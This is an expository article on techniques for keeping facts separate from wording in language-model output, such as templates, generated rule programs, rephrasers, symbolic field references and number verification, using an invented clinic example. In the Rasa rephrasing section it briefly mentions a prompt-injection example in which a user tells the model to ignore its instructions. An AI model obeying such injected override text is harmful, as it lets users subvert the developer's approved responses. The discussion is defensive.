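# Separating wording from facts in language model output

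## The division between what is said and how it is said

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, then writes by adding one word after another. Such models write well, but they state falsehoods as confidently as truths, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by the wording. One response is to have the model choose the wording and take the facts from a database field, an exact quotation, the output of another program, or a sentence that a person wrote and checked in advance. This idea is decades older than language models. How much it achieves depends on how cleanly facts can be separated from wording, which is less cleanly than one would hope.

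A *claim* is anything in a text that can be true or false of the world. *Free text* means the words the model generates itself, rather than values, quotations or sentences that come from outside.

### A clinic and its waiting times

Take an invented clinic whose record holds three figures: an average wait of 41 days in 2024, an average wait of 38 days in 2025, and a target of 30 days. A language model that has to put this into a sentence might write:

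> The clinic's **average wait** *fell* from **41 days** in **2024** to **38 days** in **2025**, but it is *still well above* the **target** of **30 days**.

The bold words are the record's values and field names. The italic words are not in the record, but arithmetic confirms two of them: "fell" is a comparison between 41 and 38, and "above" is a comparison between 38 and 30. "Well" is a judgement, because the gap is 8 days and no field defines how many days make a wide gap. The remaining words ("the", "from", "in", "to", "but it is") are the closest to pure phrasing, but swapping "from" and "to" would still make the sentence false.

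A system that protected only the numbers would therefore leave "fell" and "still well above" to the model.

### The pipeline that kept the two apart

Natural language generation, the field that builds programs to turn data into text, once treated the division as a matter of plain engineering. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, trace the distinction between strategy (what to say) and tactics (how to say it) back at least to 1977. In 1994 Ehud Reiter compared the working systems of the day and asked, in *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, whether they had converged on one design. His answer was a pipeline, a chain of modules in which each passes its result to the next. Gatt and Krahmer list six tasks along it, and the clinic's record would pass through them like this:

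1. Content determination: report both averages and the target, and leave out, say, the number of patients.
2. Text structuring: put the change between the years first and the target after it.
3. Sentence aggregation: express all of this in one sentence instead of three.
4. Lexicalisation: choose "fell" over "dropped" or "declined".
5. Referring expression generation: write "the clinic's average wait" the first time and "it" the second.
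6. Linguistic realisation: get the word order, verb forms and punctuation right.

The facts enter the program at the first stage. Later modules receive a small formal structure and express only that, so the program has no other store of facts that could introduce a stray claim. In Gatt and Krahmer's running example, software reads the heart-rate trace of a newborn in intensive care, identifies three brief drops, and produces a sentence reporting three successive bradycardias (episodes of slow heart rate) down to 69.

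Even then the division was imperfect, mostly at lexicalisation, the step that chooses the words. Gatt and Krahmer point out that a "tall" glass is shorter than a "short" man, so a program cannot choose such a word from a measurement alone; it also needs a standard of comparison. A similar problem arose in weather forecasts, where professionals varied a good deal in whether they wrote a timestamp of 00:00 as "midnight", "late evening" or just "evening".

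Later end-to-end systems replaced the pipeline with a single neural network that maps data directly to text and handles all six tasks implicitly. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) write in *Natural Language Generation* that rule-based systems tend to produce correct but stiff text, while neural systems tend to produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong. They consider it unclear how to guarantee output that is both fluent and entirely factual, and they still rate rules and templates as the most reliable choice for text released without human review.

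### One distribution for everything

A language model assigns a probability to a sentence $s$ made of the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, all in a single distribution. After "The clinic's average wait fell from 41 days in 2024 to", the candidates might include "38", "35", "about" and "just". If the correct figure is 38, choosing "35" is a factual error, whereas choosing "just" over "about" is largely a matter of style. Nothing in the calculation marks which candidates carry facts.

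Giving a language model a table of facts does not by itself separate the facts from the wording. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) describes a model that writes the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography from the article's fact table and can copy words from it. The model scores each candidate word as ordinary vocabulary, adds a score for the word's place in the table if it occurs there, and uses the totals to form one probability distribution over ordinary and table words. Being able to copy makes the model more likely to write the right birth year, but it can still write something else.

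This mixture also makes it harder to judge a model's confidence from its probabilities. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", and so look unsure when only the phrasing is uncertain. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and measured the spread across groups. They then tested how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, their method scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the spread across exact wordings.

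Training does not separate wording from facts either. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) observe in *Facts in Stats* that a model that learns by predicting the next word never sees a label that separates linguistic content from factual content. They trained small networks on artificial sequences in which they had planted 100 facts among filler with its own statistical patterns. When they made either the facts or the filler more complex, the networks learned both more slowly. The filler had a vocabulary of only three symbols, so the result is suggestive at best for models trained on internet text.

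Evidence from real models is stronger. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3, an open model, and tested each in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept one store of facts, it should be able to retrieve a fact in every format it had mastered once it could retrieve it in one. But in 47.9% of the testable cases for the smaller version of the model, and 50.3% for the larger, it still could not retrieve the fact in the other format by the expected point. In related models, they also found small sets of components whose removal impaired recall of a fact in one format but barely affected it in the others. This evidence suggests that a model has no internal table of facts that an engineer could hold fixed while letting the wording vary.

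A model's habits of wording can lead it to make claims that its data don't support. Van Deemter and Reiter's *"Lying" in computer-generated texts* gives the example of a patient who coughs. If "coughing" is very often followed by "and sneezing" in the training text, a model may report a sneeze that nobody observed.

Word-by-word writing does not explain every falsehood, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any model fitted to the distribution of language will make errors, whatever order it writes in. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any later tuning. This supports handling wording and facts separately, because wording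 mostly follows patterns and pattern-learning handles arbitrary facts worst.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) make much the same division in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Given a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte, they would leave the model the general knowledge that a person has a mother and is born somewhere at some time, and move the date, the place and the names to a database.

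### Hallucination, support and entailment

Researchers use *hallucination*, the usual word for a model's false or baseless output, to mean different things. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with what is known about the world or cannot be verified against it, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the material the model was given. The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarization would count that answer as a hallucination, but those who study general question answering would not. Liu, Gangal and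 colleagues propose that every evaluation specify a reference (the document, database or state of the world that settles what is true) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference.

When the facts come from a supplied record, the narrower term *unsupported claim* is more useful. It means a claim that the supplied facts do not back, whether or not it is true. Suppose the model adds that the clinic's wait fell because it hired a second doctor, but the record does not mention doctors. Liu and colleagues would mark the claim unknown and would not count it as a hallucination. It is still an unsupported claim, even if the clinic did hire a second doctor.

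Support rests on *entailment*: a source entails a sentence if, whenever the source is true, the sentence must be true as well. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, checks entailment in both directions, from the input to the output and back, and gets a classification that also catches omissions. Applied to the clinic, it looks like this:

| Output | Record entails output? | Output entails record? | Diagnosis |
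|---|---|---|---|
| The average wait was 41 days in 2024 and 38 in 2025, against a target of 30. | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| The average wait was 38 days in 2025. | Yes | No | Too weak: it omits something |
| The average wait was 41 days in 2024 and 38 in 2025, against a target of 30, and the clinic hired a doctor. | No | Yes | Too strong: it adds something |
| The clinic hired a doctor. | No | No | Independent of the record |
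| The average wait was 45 days in 2025. | No | No | Contradicts the record |

Only the first two outputs are free of unsupported claims. The scheme gives clear answers as long as the wording is precise. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees, and doubts that automatic tests of entailment can handle such vague words. "Well above the target" raises the same difficulty.

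### Where a fact can be fixed

The most common way to supply facts is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which software fetches documents or data relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. RAG improves the input but doesn't change how the model writes, so the model still generates the 38 in the answer the same way it generates every other word, by sampling from a probability distribution. Stricter designs either keep the model from generating the value or check it afterwards, and they differ in when they do this.

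| Moment | Design | How the 38 reaches the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Template: a passage that someone wrote in advance, with slots (marked places for values) | Software fills the slot from the record |
| During writing | Symbolic reference: the name of a data field in place of its value | The model writes "wait_2025", and a renderer, which is ordinary software, swaps in 38 |
| During writing | Verbatim span: text copied character for character from a source | The answer contains the clinic's own sentence about its 38-day average |
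| During writing | Lookup | The model stops, queries a database, and carries on from the value that comes back |
| In training | Facts kept out of the model's weights | The model never memorised the figure and has to get it from outside |
| After writing | Attribution and checking | The model writes 38 itself, and a later step links it to the field and tests the sentence |

Designers can combine these interventions. Zhao and colleagues train a model to leave specific facts to a database and then have it look them up as it writes, while *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removes cues to particular entities during training and relies on evidence supplied with the question. The later designers intervene, the more freedom the model has had and the more checking its output needs.

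### A matching value, a true record, a supported sentence

Descriptions of these systems often run together three guarantees, and a system can offer any one of them without the others.

**The value matches the record.** If software copies 38 from the field for 2025, the reader sees 38. This guarantee is as dependable as the software, and it covers only the slot the software fills. It does not ensure that the value came from the right field. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* that when two fields hold the same value, a reference to the wrong one still produces correct text. If the clinic also employs 38 people, a sentence that takes its waiting time from the staff count will be correct until the staff count changes.

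Separating wording from facts produces accurate text only if the record is true. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues address data that is "known (or assumed) to be trustworthy", but data that is only assumed to be trustworthy may be wrong. A clerk may have typed 38 for 83, or the clinic may start its count on the day it opens a referral letter rather than the day the doctor sent it. No arrangement of slots and renderers would detect either problem, and each would reproduce the wrong figure.

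**Support is judged for the whole sentence.** "The clinic's average wait worsened to 38 days in 2025, from 41 in 2024" gives two correct values, and the record they come from may have no errors, but the sentence is false because a shorter wait is an improvement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a source P supports a sentence s if a generic hearer would agree that "According to P, s". In its example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. The sentence that he was 25 at the time passes, although the paragraph never gives his age, because the test allows inference and arithmetic. By the same reasoning, "fell" passes for the clinic and "worsened" fails.

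Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded source quality and real-world truth from this test, which need separate measures. The test also requires more judgment than matching a value, where a program can compare two strings and return yes or no. Support depends on a hearer who agrees "with a chosen level of confidence". Trained annotators who applied the test reached moderate to high agreement with one another, depending on the task.

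## Templates and rules that fix the facts in advance

Judging whether a whole sentence has support is hard to automate. A template system avoids having to do this while producing text, because a person writes the wording in advance and ordinary software only picks sentences and fills in values. Gatt and Krahmer give the example of a football template with slots for a player, a team and a minute, which can report any goal in any match.

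### The clinic as a template system

The author of such a system starts with a schema, a list of the fields a record may contain and the kind of value each can hold. The clinic's schema has three fields, `wait_2024`, `wait_2025` and `target`, all whole numbers of days. The author then writes templates and gives each one a condition that the record must meet before the software may use it:

| Condition | Template |
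|---|---|
| `wait_2025` is less than `wait_2024` | The clinic's average wait fell from [wait_2024] days in 2024 to [wait_2025] days in 2025. |
| `wait_2025` is more than `wait_2024` | The clinic's average wait rose from [wait_2024] days in 2024 to [wait_2025] days in 2025. |
| The two are equal | The clinic's average wait stayed at [wait_2025] days in 2025. |
| `wait_2024` is missing | The clinic's average wait was [wait_2025] days in 2025. |
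| `wait_2025` is more than `target` | That is [wait_2025 − target] days above the target of [target] days. |
| `wait_2025` is at most `target` | That meets the target of [target] days. |

Since 38 is less than 41 and more than 30, the software picks the "fell" and "above" templates, subtracts 30 from 38 and prints: "The clinic's average wait fell from 41 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025. That is 8 days above the target of 30 days."

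The conditions specify when a phrase can be used, which a language model would otherwise decide without an explicit rule. To write "still above the target", the template's author has to add a condition that the 2024 average was above it too. To write "well above", the author has to decide how many days count as "well", and anyone who disagrees can look up the number. *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot* (2021) describes a chatbot in which every template likewise has preconditions on the facts it expresses.

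Templates can produce grammatical errors when a value changes. If the 2025 average had been 31, the software would have printed "1 days above the target". Reiter gives a similar example in *NLG vs. Templates*, where "*N* iterations were run" is ungrammatical when N is 1. He rewords it as "Number of iterations run: N", which is correct for every N but reads like a form. The clinic's author could instead write a small function that returns "day" or "days". The chatbot uses a more general method, in which developers link a word's tense or number to the slot that determines it. Values also need formatting, which *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Kale and Rastogi, 2020) does with reusable rules that turn "18:40" into "6:40 pm" and a numeric date into "6th March".

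### One check for every future record

All this work buys a guarantee that covers whole sentences. Write $d$ for a record, $t$ for a template, $C_t$ for its condition and $F(t,d)$ for the text that results from filling $t$ with values from $d$. The template is safe if

$$\text{for every } d:\quad C_t(d) \;\Rightarrow\; d \text{ entails } F(t,d).$$

A person can check this once, by reading the template and its condition, and the result holds for every later record. *TempLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) states that every output of its own template system is faithful to the data as long as no template contains an error. The condition needs checking too, because without it the "fell" template would be correct for 2025 but false in the first year that waits went up.

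The guarantee covers only what the author foresaw. If the clinic starts recording the share of appointments it cancels, the system will not report the new figure until someone adds the field, writes sentences for a rise, a fall and no change, and decides how they fit with the existing sentences.

The number of templates can also grow quickly. With $n$ optional fields, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations that might each need a template, or 255 for eight fields. The restaurant dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has eight fields and contains 109 combinations. Writing one template per fact requires fewer templates but produces choppy text. In one of Kale and Rastogi's examples, separate templates produce four consecutive sentences for a flight's airline, departure time, absence of stops and price.

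The reported work of writing templates varies. Kale and Rastogi needed about 15 to 30 simple templates for most services, such as ride booking, partly because they left the grammar to a later step. *Dialogue Summaries as Dialogue States (DS2)* (2022) reports about a week of one expert's time for 30 slots in five domains, including writing the rules that convert the sentences back into data. *SynthDST* (2024) reduced the work by using placeholders for the domain and slot names, so it needed templates for only 22 types of dialogue move. Such templates carry over to new domains, but they can't use a phrase that suits only one domain.

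### Rules that a language model writes once

A language model can write the templates without writing the final text. Zhang and colleagues trained BART, a small language model from 2019, to describe restaurants, then replaced the values in its descriptions with field names, so that "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" became "[name] is a [food] restaurant". They kept the templates that BART rated as probable across many similar records. In the finished system, BART chooses among the templates and alternative forms of a value, but it cannot add words of its own. They tested the system on 54 records that put well-known names in unfamiliar places, such as a German restaurant called McDonald's in the Central Park area. The template system got none of them wrong, while BART writing freely got 83% wrong, once describing Central Park as a restaurant.

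The main danger in extracting templates automatically is that a fact stays in the wording. People may describe a rating of "3 out of 5" as "average", and software that searches for the value will miss it. The template then calls every restaurant average. When Zhang and colleagues extracted templates directly from human descriptions, 37% of the templates contained a leftover value, and the resulting system made almost eight times as many errors as BART. In their own system, 5% of the templates still contained one. That system made no errors on the test data, but a person should still read the templates before anyone relies on them.

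Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, removed the model from the running system altogether. They used WebNLG, a standard dataset that pairs short texts with facts in the form of triples: a subject, a predicate and an object, as in (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). For each training example, a language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote a rule in Python that turns triples with those predicates into a text like the human one. To describe new data, the software then works as follows:

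1. It finds the rule that covers the largest set of the given facts, and applies it.
2. It sets those facts aside and repeats the search with the rest.
3. If no rule covers a fact, it prints the subject, predicate and object in a row.

If the clinic's system had a rule for the two averages but none for the target, the target would come out as something like "Clinic target wait 30 days". This is ugly, but it states nothing that isn't in the record. Always applying the largest rule first can also produce fragments like this. Given four facts, a rule for three of them leaves the fourth to the fallback, even if two rules for two facts each would have put all four in proper sentences.

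A rule modelled on one example can hard-code a relation as well as a value. If the waiting time fell in the example, the code may contain the word "fell" without comparing the old and new times. Matching on predicates alone would not reveal this problem.

The rules scored higher on BLEU and BLEURT, two automatic measures that compare a text with human-written ones, than the same Llama model prompted to write the text directly. They also produced fewer hallucinations than BART trained on the same data and ran on a single ordinary processor in a fraction of the time. Their lead in quality may not hold against newer models. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) lists a BLEU score of 0.328 for these rules and 0.362 for the newer Llama 3.3 prompted directly.

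Lango and Dušek's bigger complaint is that the earlier method produced more than 113,000 rules for WebNLG. At ten seconds per rule, a person would need almost eight working weeks to read them all. Each rule is readable, but the guarantee depends on someone checking every rule once, which is impractical for a set this large.

Their replacement is one program for each of 16 subject areas, averaging 168 lines. They prompted language models in separate roles to write test cases, design the program and code it function by function. Software runs the tests, Llama 3.3 checks whether each output matches its input, and another model chooses whether to repair individual functions or start again from a new design. The process needs no human-written texts. The finished programs produce text without a language model and handle the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. BART took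 249 seconds and Llama 3.3 took 6,360, both on a graphics processor.

Six specialists then checked the outputs for 100 inputs, without finding a single hallucination in the text from the programs that GPT-4.1 had written:

| Share of 100 outputs with | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3, prompted | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the data do not support | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names | 0% | 7% | 22% |
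| Missing facts | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical wording | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Finding no errors in 100 outputs does not prove that errors never occur. If 3% of all outputs contained an error, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. On the full test set, Llama 3.3 acting as judge flagged added facts in 2.9% of the programs' outputs, so the two results are compatible, though some of those flags may be wrong.

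Lango and Dušek also used data in which the names of people and places had already been swapped, making the facts false. The judge flagged additions in 20.9% of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote from these data, up from 2.7% for the true version. For the programs, the figure rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. The programs have no stored knowledge of the world that could conflict with their input, which probably explains much of the gap. But Llama 3.3 was also the judge, so its knowledge may have distorted the count.

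Errors in a program are at least easy to find and fix. Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in each of 25 outputs and asked two programmers which line of code had produced it. The programmers were right every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. They also repaired every omission that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes. But they could not read the code and list every sentence it might produce, because the program assembles sentences from parts. Lango and Dušek accept that false output remains possible and recommend thorough testing before deployment.

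### Rephrasing an approved template

Some designers reverse the order, so that a person writes the template and a language model rewords it for the reader. Kale and Rastogi did this to make choppy text more fluent. Their software fills one simple template per fact and joins the results, then T5, a small language model, rewrites them as a single reply. The four sentences about the flight became two. The rewritten replies failed to reproduce at least one value correctly in 0.4% of cases on a dataset covering 20 domains, and in 1.85% on a second dataset. The unaltered templates have no such errors because the software inserts the values directly.

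These rates are low, but the measure checks only for the values. In another of Kale and Rastogi's examples, models without templates called an actor the film's director. The name was correct, so the measure would count no error. The rewritten template still called him an actor. This suggests that the template helped with more than the values, but a single example cannot show how often that happens.

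*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Human raters scored English texts on a seven-point scale for whether they contained only information from the input. On familiar kinds of data, a system that used a small T5 model to rewrite rule-generated text averaged 4.50, the lowest of seven systems, while a system that used rules alone averaged 5.47. The two systems had different rules, so the rewriting may not explain the whole difference.

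A deployed version comes from Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots. Developers can switch on its rephraser for single responses or for all of them. The prompt printed in *LLMs for Natural Language Generation*, an early version of Rasa's documentation, contains the conversation so far, the approved response, and an instruction to stay close to the original and retain its meaning.

The model does not always comply. In the documentation's demonstration, the approved response to a request for pizza is that the bot is "not sure how to respond to that". One rephrased version says the bot does not know "how to do that", which describes what it can do instead of what it understood. Another offers to direct the user to a "help faq" that the approved text does not mention.

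Rasa warns that rephrasing can change the meaning, and recommends a low temperature to reduce the risk. Temperature is a setting, $T$, that reshapes the model's probabilities before it picks a word. A word with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A low temperature makes the model choose its most probable wording more often, whether or not that wording is faithful to the template. Suppose the model gives a faithful word a probability of 90% and a misleading one 10%. At Rasa's default temperature of 0.3, the misleading word's probability drops below 0.1%, and at the maximum of 2.0, it rises to 25%. But if the misleading word starts at 60% and the faithful one at 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the misleading word's probability to about 79%.

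Unlike a fixed template, rephrasing also lets users influence the text, because their messages are part of the prompt. Rasa warns that someone could tell the model to ignore its instructions and say "i am a teapot". Rasa's *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* (2025) reports that smaller models tended to elaborate too much and sometimes shifted the meaning, especially in long conversations with many factual details. Rasa advises developers to use rephrasing only where they need it, such as for small talk.

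The underlying problem is that the model rewrites the text after the facts have been filled in. Rasa describes the rephraser as taking an existing response and replacing it with a new one. If that response contains the clinic's filled-in sentence, the model receives the 38 as ordinary text and has to generate it again, along with "fell", "from" and "to". The author checked $F(t,d)$, but the reader gets a new text that the model wrote after seeing $F(t,d)$. Even with a good model, the template no longer guarantees that the facts are correct, because their accuracy now depends on the model's error rate.

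Developers can recover part of the guarantee by having the model rephrase the template before the values are filled in. The model receives "fell from [wait_2024] days in 2024 to [wait_2025] days in 2025" and has to leave the bracketed names unchanged. Software checks that each name appears exactly once and that the model has added no new figures. If the check fails, the software uses the approved wording instead. It then inserts the values. Kale and Rastogi mention an earlier dialogue system that generated sentences with placeholders and filled them afterwards. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues let the model write the entire text around such placeholders.

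This protects the values but not the rest of the sentence. The check would still pass if the model changed "fell" to "worsened" or swapped the two names. The model also cannot choose between "day" and "days" for a number it hasn't seen, so the system needs the grammar code again. If a developer mainly wants variety, it is safer to have the model write twenty versions of each template in advance and have a person approve them. This keeps the full guarantee, but the replies can no longer respond to what the user has just said.

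## Text with references that software replaces with values

A language model that rewords an approved template still depends on sentences that a person wrote. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues remove that dependence with *symbolically grounded generation*, or SymGen. The model writes the whole text and puts field names where the values belong, so in effect it writes a new template for every record.

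### From field names to a finished sentence

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the model's vocabulary and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of field names in the data. The model writes a symbolic text

$$\tilde{y} \in (\mathcal{V} \cup \mathcal{F})^*,$$

which is a sequence of any length that mixes words and field names in any order. A renderer then replaces every field name with its value and leaves the words alone. Given the clinic's record, the model might write:

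> The clinic's average wait fell from [wait_2024] days in 2024 to [wait_2025] days in 2025.

The renderer inserts 41 and 38. It also records where each value came from, so the interface can highlight the 38 and show its field when a reader hovers over it. Everything else is free text, including "fell" and both years.

The method needs no special training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues put the data in the prompt and ask the model to write field names in the notation of Jinja, a widely used template language. The prompt contains the values as well as the names, so the model can compare 38 with 41 and choose "fell". But it can also write "38" directly, bypassing the renderer.

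In the direct variant, the model writes the symbolic text in one step. In the indirect variant, it first writes an ordinary text and is then given a second prompt to replace the values with field names. The indirect variant should preserve the quality of ordinary writing, but it uses roughly twice as many tokens. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used it only with GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 often wrote field names straight away instead of following the two-step instruction.

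Jinja can also calculate, so the model can write [wait_2025 − target] and the renderer prints 8. In one basketball report, GPT-4 added a team's points from the first two quarters to get a half-time score that the data did not contain, and both quarter scores stayed linked to their fields. The renderer does the arithmetic instead of the model, which helps when the numbers are large. On 200 school maths problems with numbers of up to seven digits, GPT-4 solved 64.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text, 75.0% with SymGen, and 79.5% when it wrote a complete program for each problem.

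The model still decides what to calculate. In one error that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report, the model added 1 to values for no reason. The renderer did the sum correctly and linked the result to real fields, but the number was wrong.

A reference can also fail to render, because the field does not exist or the model has made a syntax error. If one reference fails, the renderer prints "undefined" in its place. If the error breaks the whole template, the reader sees a notice that the text is not available. In the tests on biographies and basketball reports, at most 4% of outputs contained a failed reference, and at most 2% failed completely. Readers can easily notice these failures, unlike a wrong number that the model writes directly, which looks like any other number.

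### What the 2023 experiments found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The main tests used SynthBio, which describes invented people with about 19 fields each, and RotoWire, which describes basketball games with about 644 fields each. The table gives BLEU scores for models given one or two examples of the task.

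| Task and model | Ordinary text | Direct SymGen | Indirect SymGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 30.98 | 32.43 | not tested |
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 32.43 | 36.83 | 37.56 |
| Basketball, GPT-3.5 | 12.26 | 9.10 | not tested |
| Basketball, GPT-4 | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

Writing field names in place of values raised BLEU scores on short records and lowered them on long ones. Without examples, it also lowered GPT-3.5's score on biographies, from 31.15 to 26.64. BLEU measures similarity of wording, so these differences may have little to do with accuracy.

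A third test did measure accuracy, checking whether remembered facts would override the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took 167 famous scientists, made versions of them with altered facts, and had GPT-3.5 write obituaries. They then had GPT-3.5 answer questions using only the obituaries, and compared its answers with the data. Without examples, 71.8% of answers matched for SymGen and 69.1% for ordinary text. With two examples, SymGen was slightly behind, at 78.6% against 79.3%, partly because its obituaries left out slightly more facts and missing facts counted as wrong answers. When the researchers excluded unanswered questions, SymGen was ahead in both settings, but by less than four points.

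SymGen's references were far more accurate than links added afterwards. Three of the researchers judged whether each reference in reports on 20 basketball games pointed to the correct field for its sentence. SymGen's references were right 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a simple program searched the finished text for values from the data and linked each match to its field. Its links were right 35.40% and 46.10% of the time, respectively. In a record with hundreds of fields, a number such as 7 can match many of them.

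Even at 99.5% accuracy per reference, a report with 50 references has about a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong reference, if errors are independent.

The researchers also tested whether the links help people check a text. They recruited 60 people online and showed each four basketball reports beside the data, two with links and two without. On average, half of the reports contained one planted error. Participants took 1.98 minutes per report with links and 2.50 without, about 20% less time. They also felt slightly more confident with links, and 83% agreed that the links made the task easier, but they were no better at telling correct reports from incorrect ones.

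This result is more discouraging than it first looks, because the links showed exactly what was wrong and people still did not catch more errors. The researchers had made each error by swapping a reference for another whose value was within two units of the original. In a practice example, a report gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

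The study also contained no planted errors in the model's own words. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* presents the unhighlighted text as a guide to the phrases that need extra attention. Without such errors, the experiment cannot show whether readers use it that way or whether a page full of linked numbers makes them trust the words in between.

### Numbers that software checks before display

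In SymGen, software writes the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) instead has the model write them and software check them, so the model can round a figure or write "about 38" within set limits. Solatorio works at the World Bank, where a chatbot that misquoted a country's growth rate would seriously embarrass the institution.

The system first retrieves the relevant data as a set of entries. Each entry has the form

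$$c = \langle \text{id}, \text{indicator}, \text{entity}, \text{time}, v^*, u, m \rangle,$$

where $v^*$ is the reference value, $u$ its unit and $m$ further details such as the version of the dataset. Solatorio calls each entry a claim, although it is a row of data and not a sentence. Suppose the clinic's database stores the 2025 average unrounded, as 37.6 days. The two averages become

- $\langle$ w24, average wait, the clinic, 2024, 41, days $\rangle$
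- $\langle$ w25, average wait, the clinic, 2025, 37.6, days $\rangle$

with $m$ left out. When the model uses a number from an entry, it has to wrap it in a tag that names the entry, as in `<claim id="w25">38</claim>`. The result is a *claim-bound token*: an identifier, a displayed number and, optionally, the policy for checking it. The verifier looks up the entry and compares $v^*$ with $\hat{v}$, which is the displayed number converted to the entry's unit. Solatorio defines four rules for this comparison:

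- **Exact:** $\hat{v} = v^*$.
- **Rounded:** $\operatorname{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \operatorname{round}_d(v^*)$, where $d$ is the number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$ for some approved scale $s$. With $s = 1000$, "12K" matches 12,000.
- **Tolerance:** $v^* - \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|) \le \hat{v} \le v^* + \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|)$, and the token includes a qualifier such as "about". Here $\delta$ is an absolute margin and $\rho$ a relative one.

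A policy $\Pi$ lists the rules that an application permits, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. The reader then sees each number as *verified*, *flagged* or *bare*. A verified number has a tag and has passed, a flagged number has a tag but has failed, and a bare number has no tag, so the software has nothing to compare it with.

Below are some ways the model might report the clinic's 2025 average. Each policy permits a single rule. The tolerance is one day or 5%, whichever is greater, so it accepts anything from 35.72 to 39.48 days.

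| The model writes | Exact | Rounded to whole days | "About", within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.6, tagged | Verified | Verified | Flagged: no qualifier |
| 38, tagged | Flagged | Verified | Flagged: no qualifier |
| 38.4, tagged | Flagged | Verified | Flagged: no qualifier |
| "about 39", tagged | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| "about 41", tagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 38, untagged | Bare | Bare | Bare |

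The third row shows a flaw in the rounding rule. The rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it accepts 38.4, which is neither the stored value nor a correct rounding of it. Comparing the unrounded $\hat{v}$ with $\operatorname{round}_d(v^*)$ would fix this.

The tolerance also needs care. If the application allowed 10% instead of 5%, the upper limit would rise to 41.36 days, and "about 41" would count as verified for 2025. The clinic's whole improvement since 2024 would fall within the tolerance.

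An exact-match policy, by contrast, can flag reasonable rounding. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's data gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged it. Solatorio would require exact matches for quantities such as drug doses, allow rounding to one decimal for growth rates, and accept "about" only in journalism. He also suggests that data providers publish suitable rules with their data, so that developers don't have to write their own for each application.

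### Why the check cannot verify an invented number

Let $R(t, c; \Pi)$ be 1 if token $t$ matches entry $c$ under policy $\Pi$, and 0 otherwise. Solatorio's soundness theorem is

$$t \text{ is labelled verified} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an entry } c \text{ with } R(t, c; \Pi) = 1.$$

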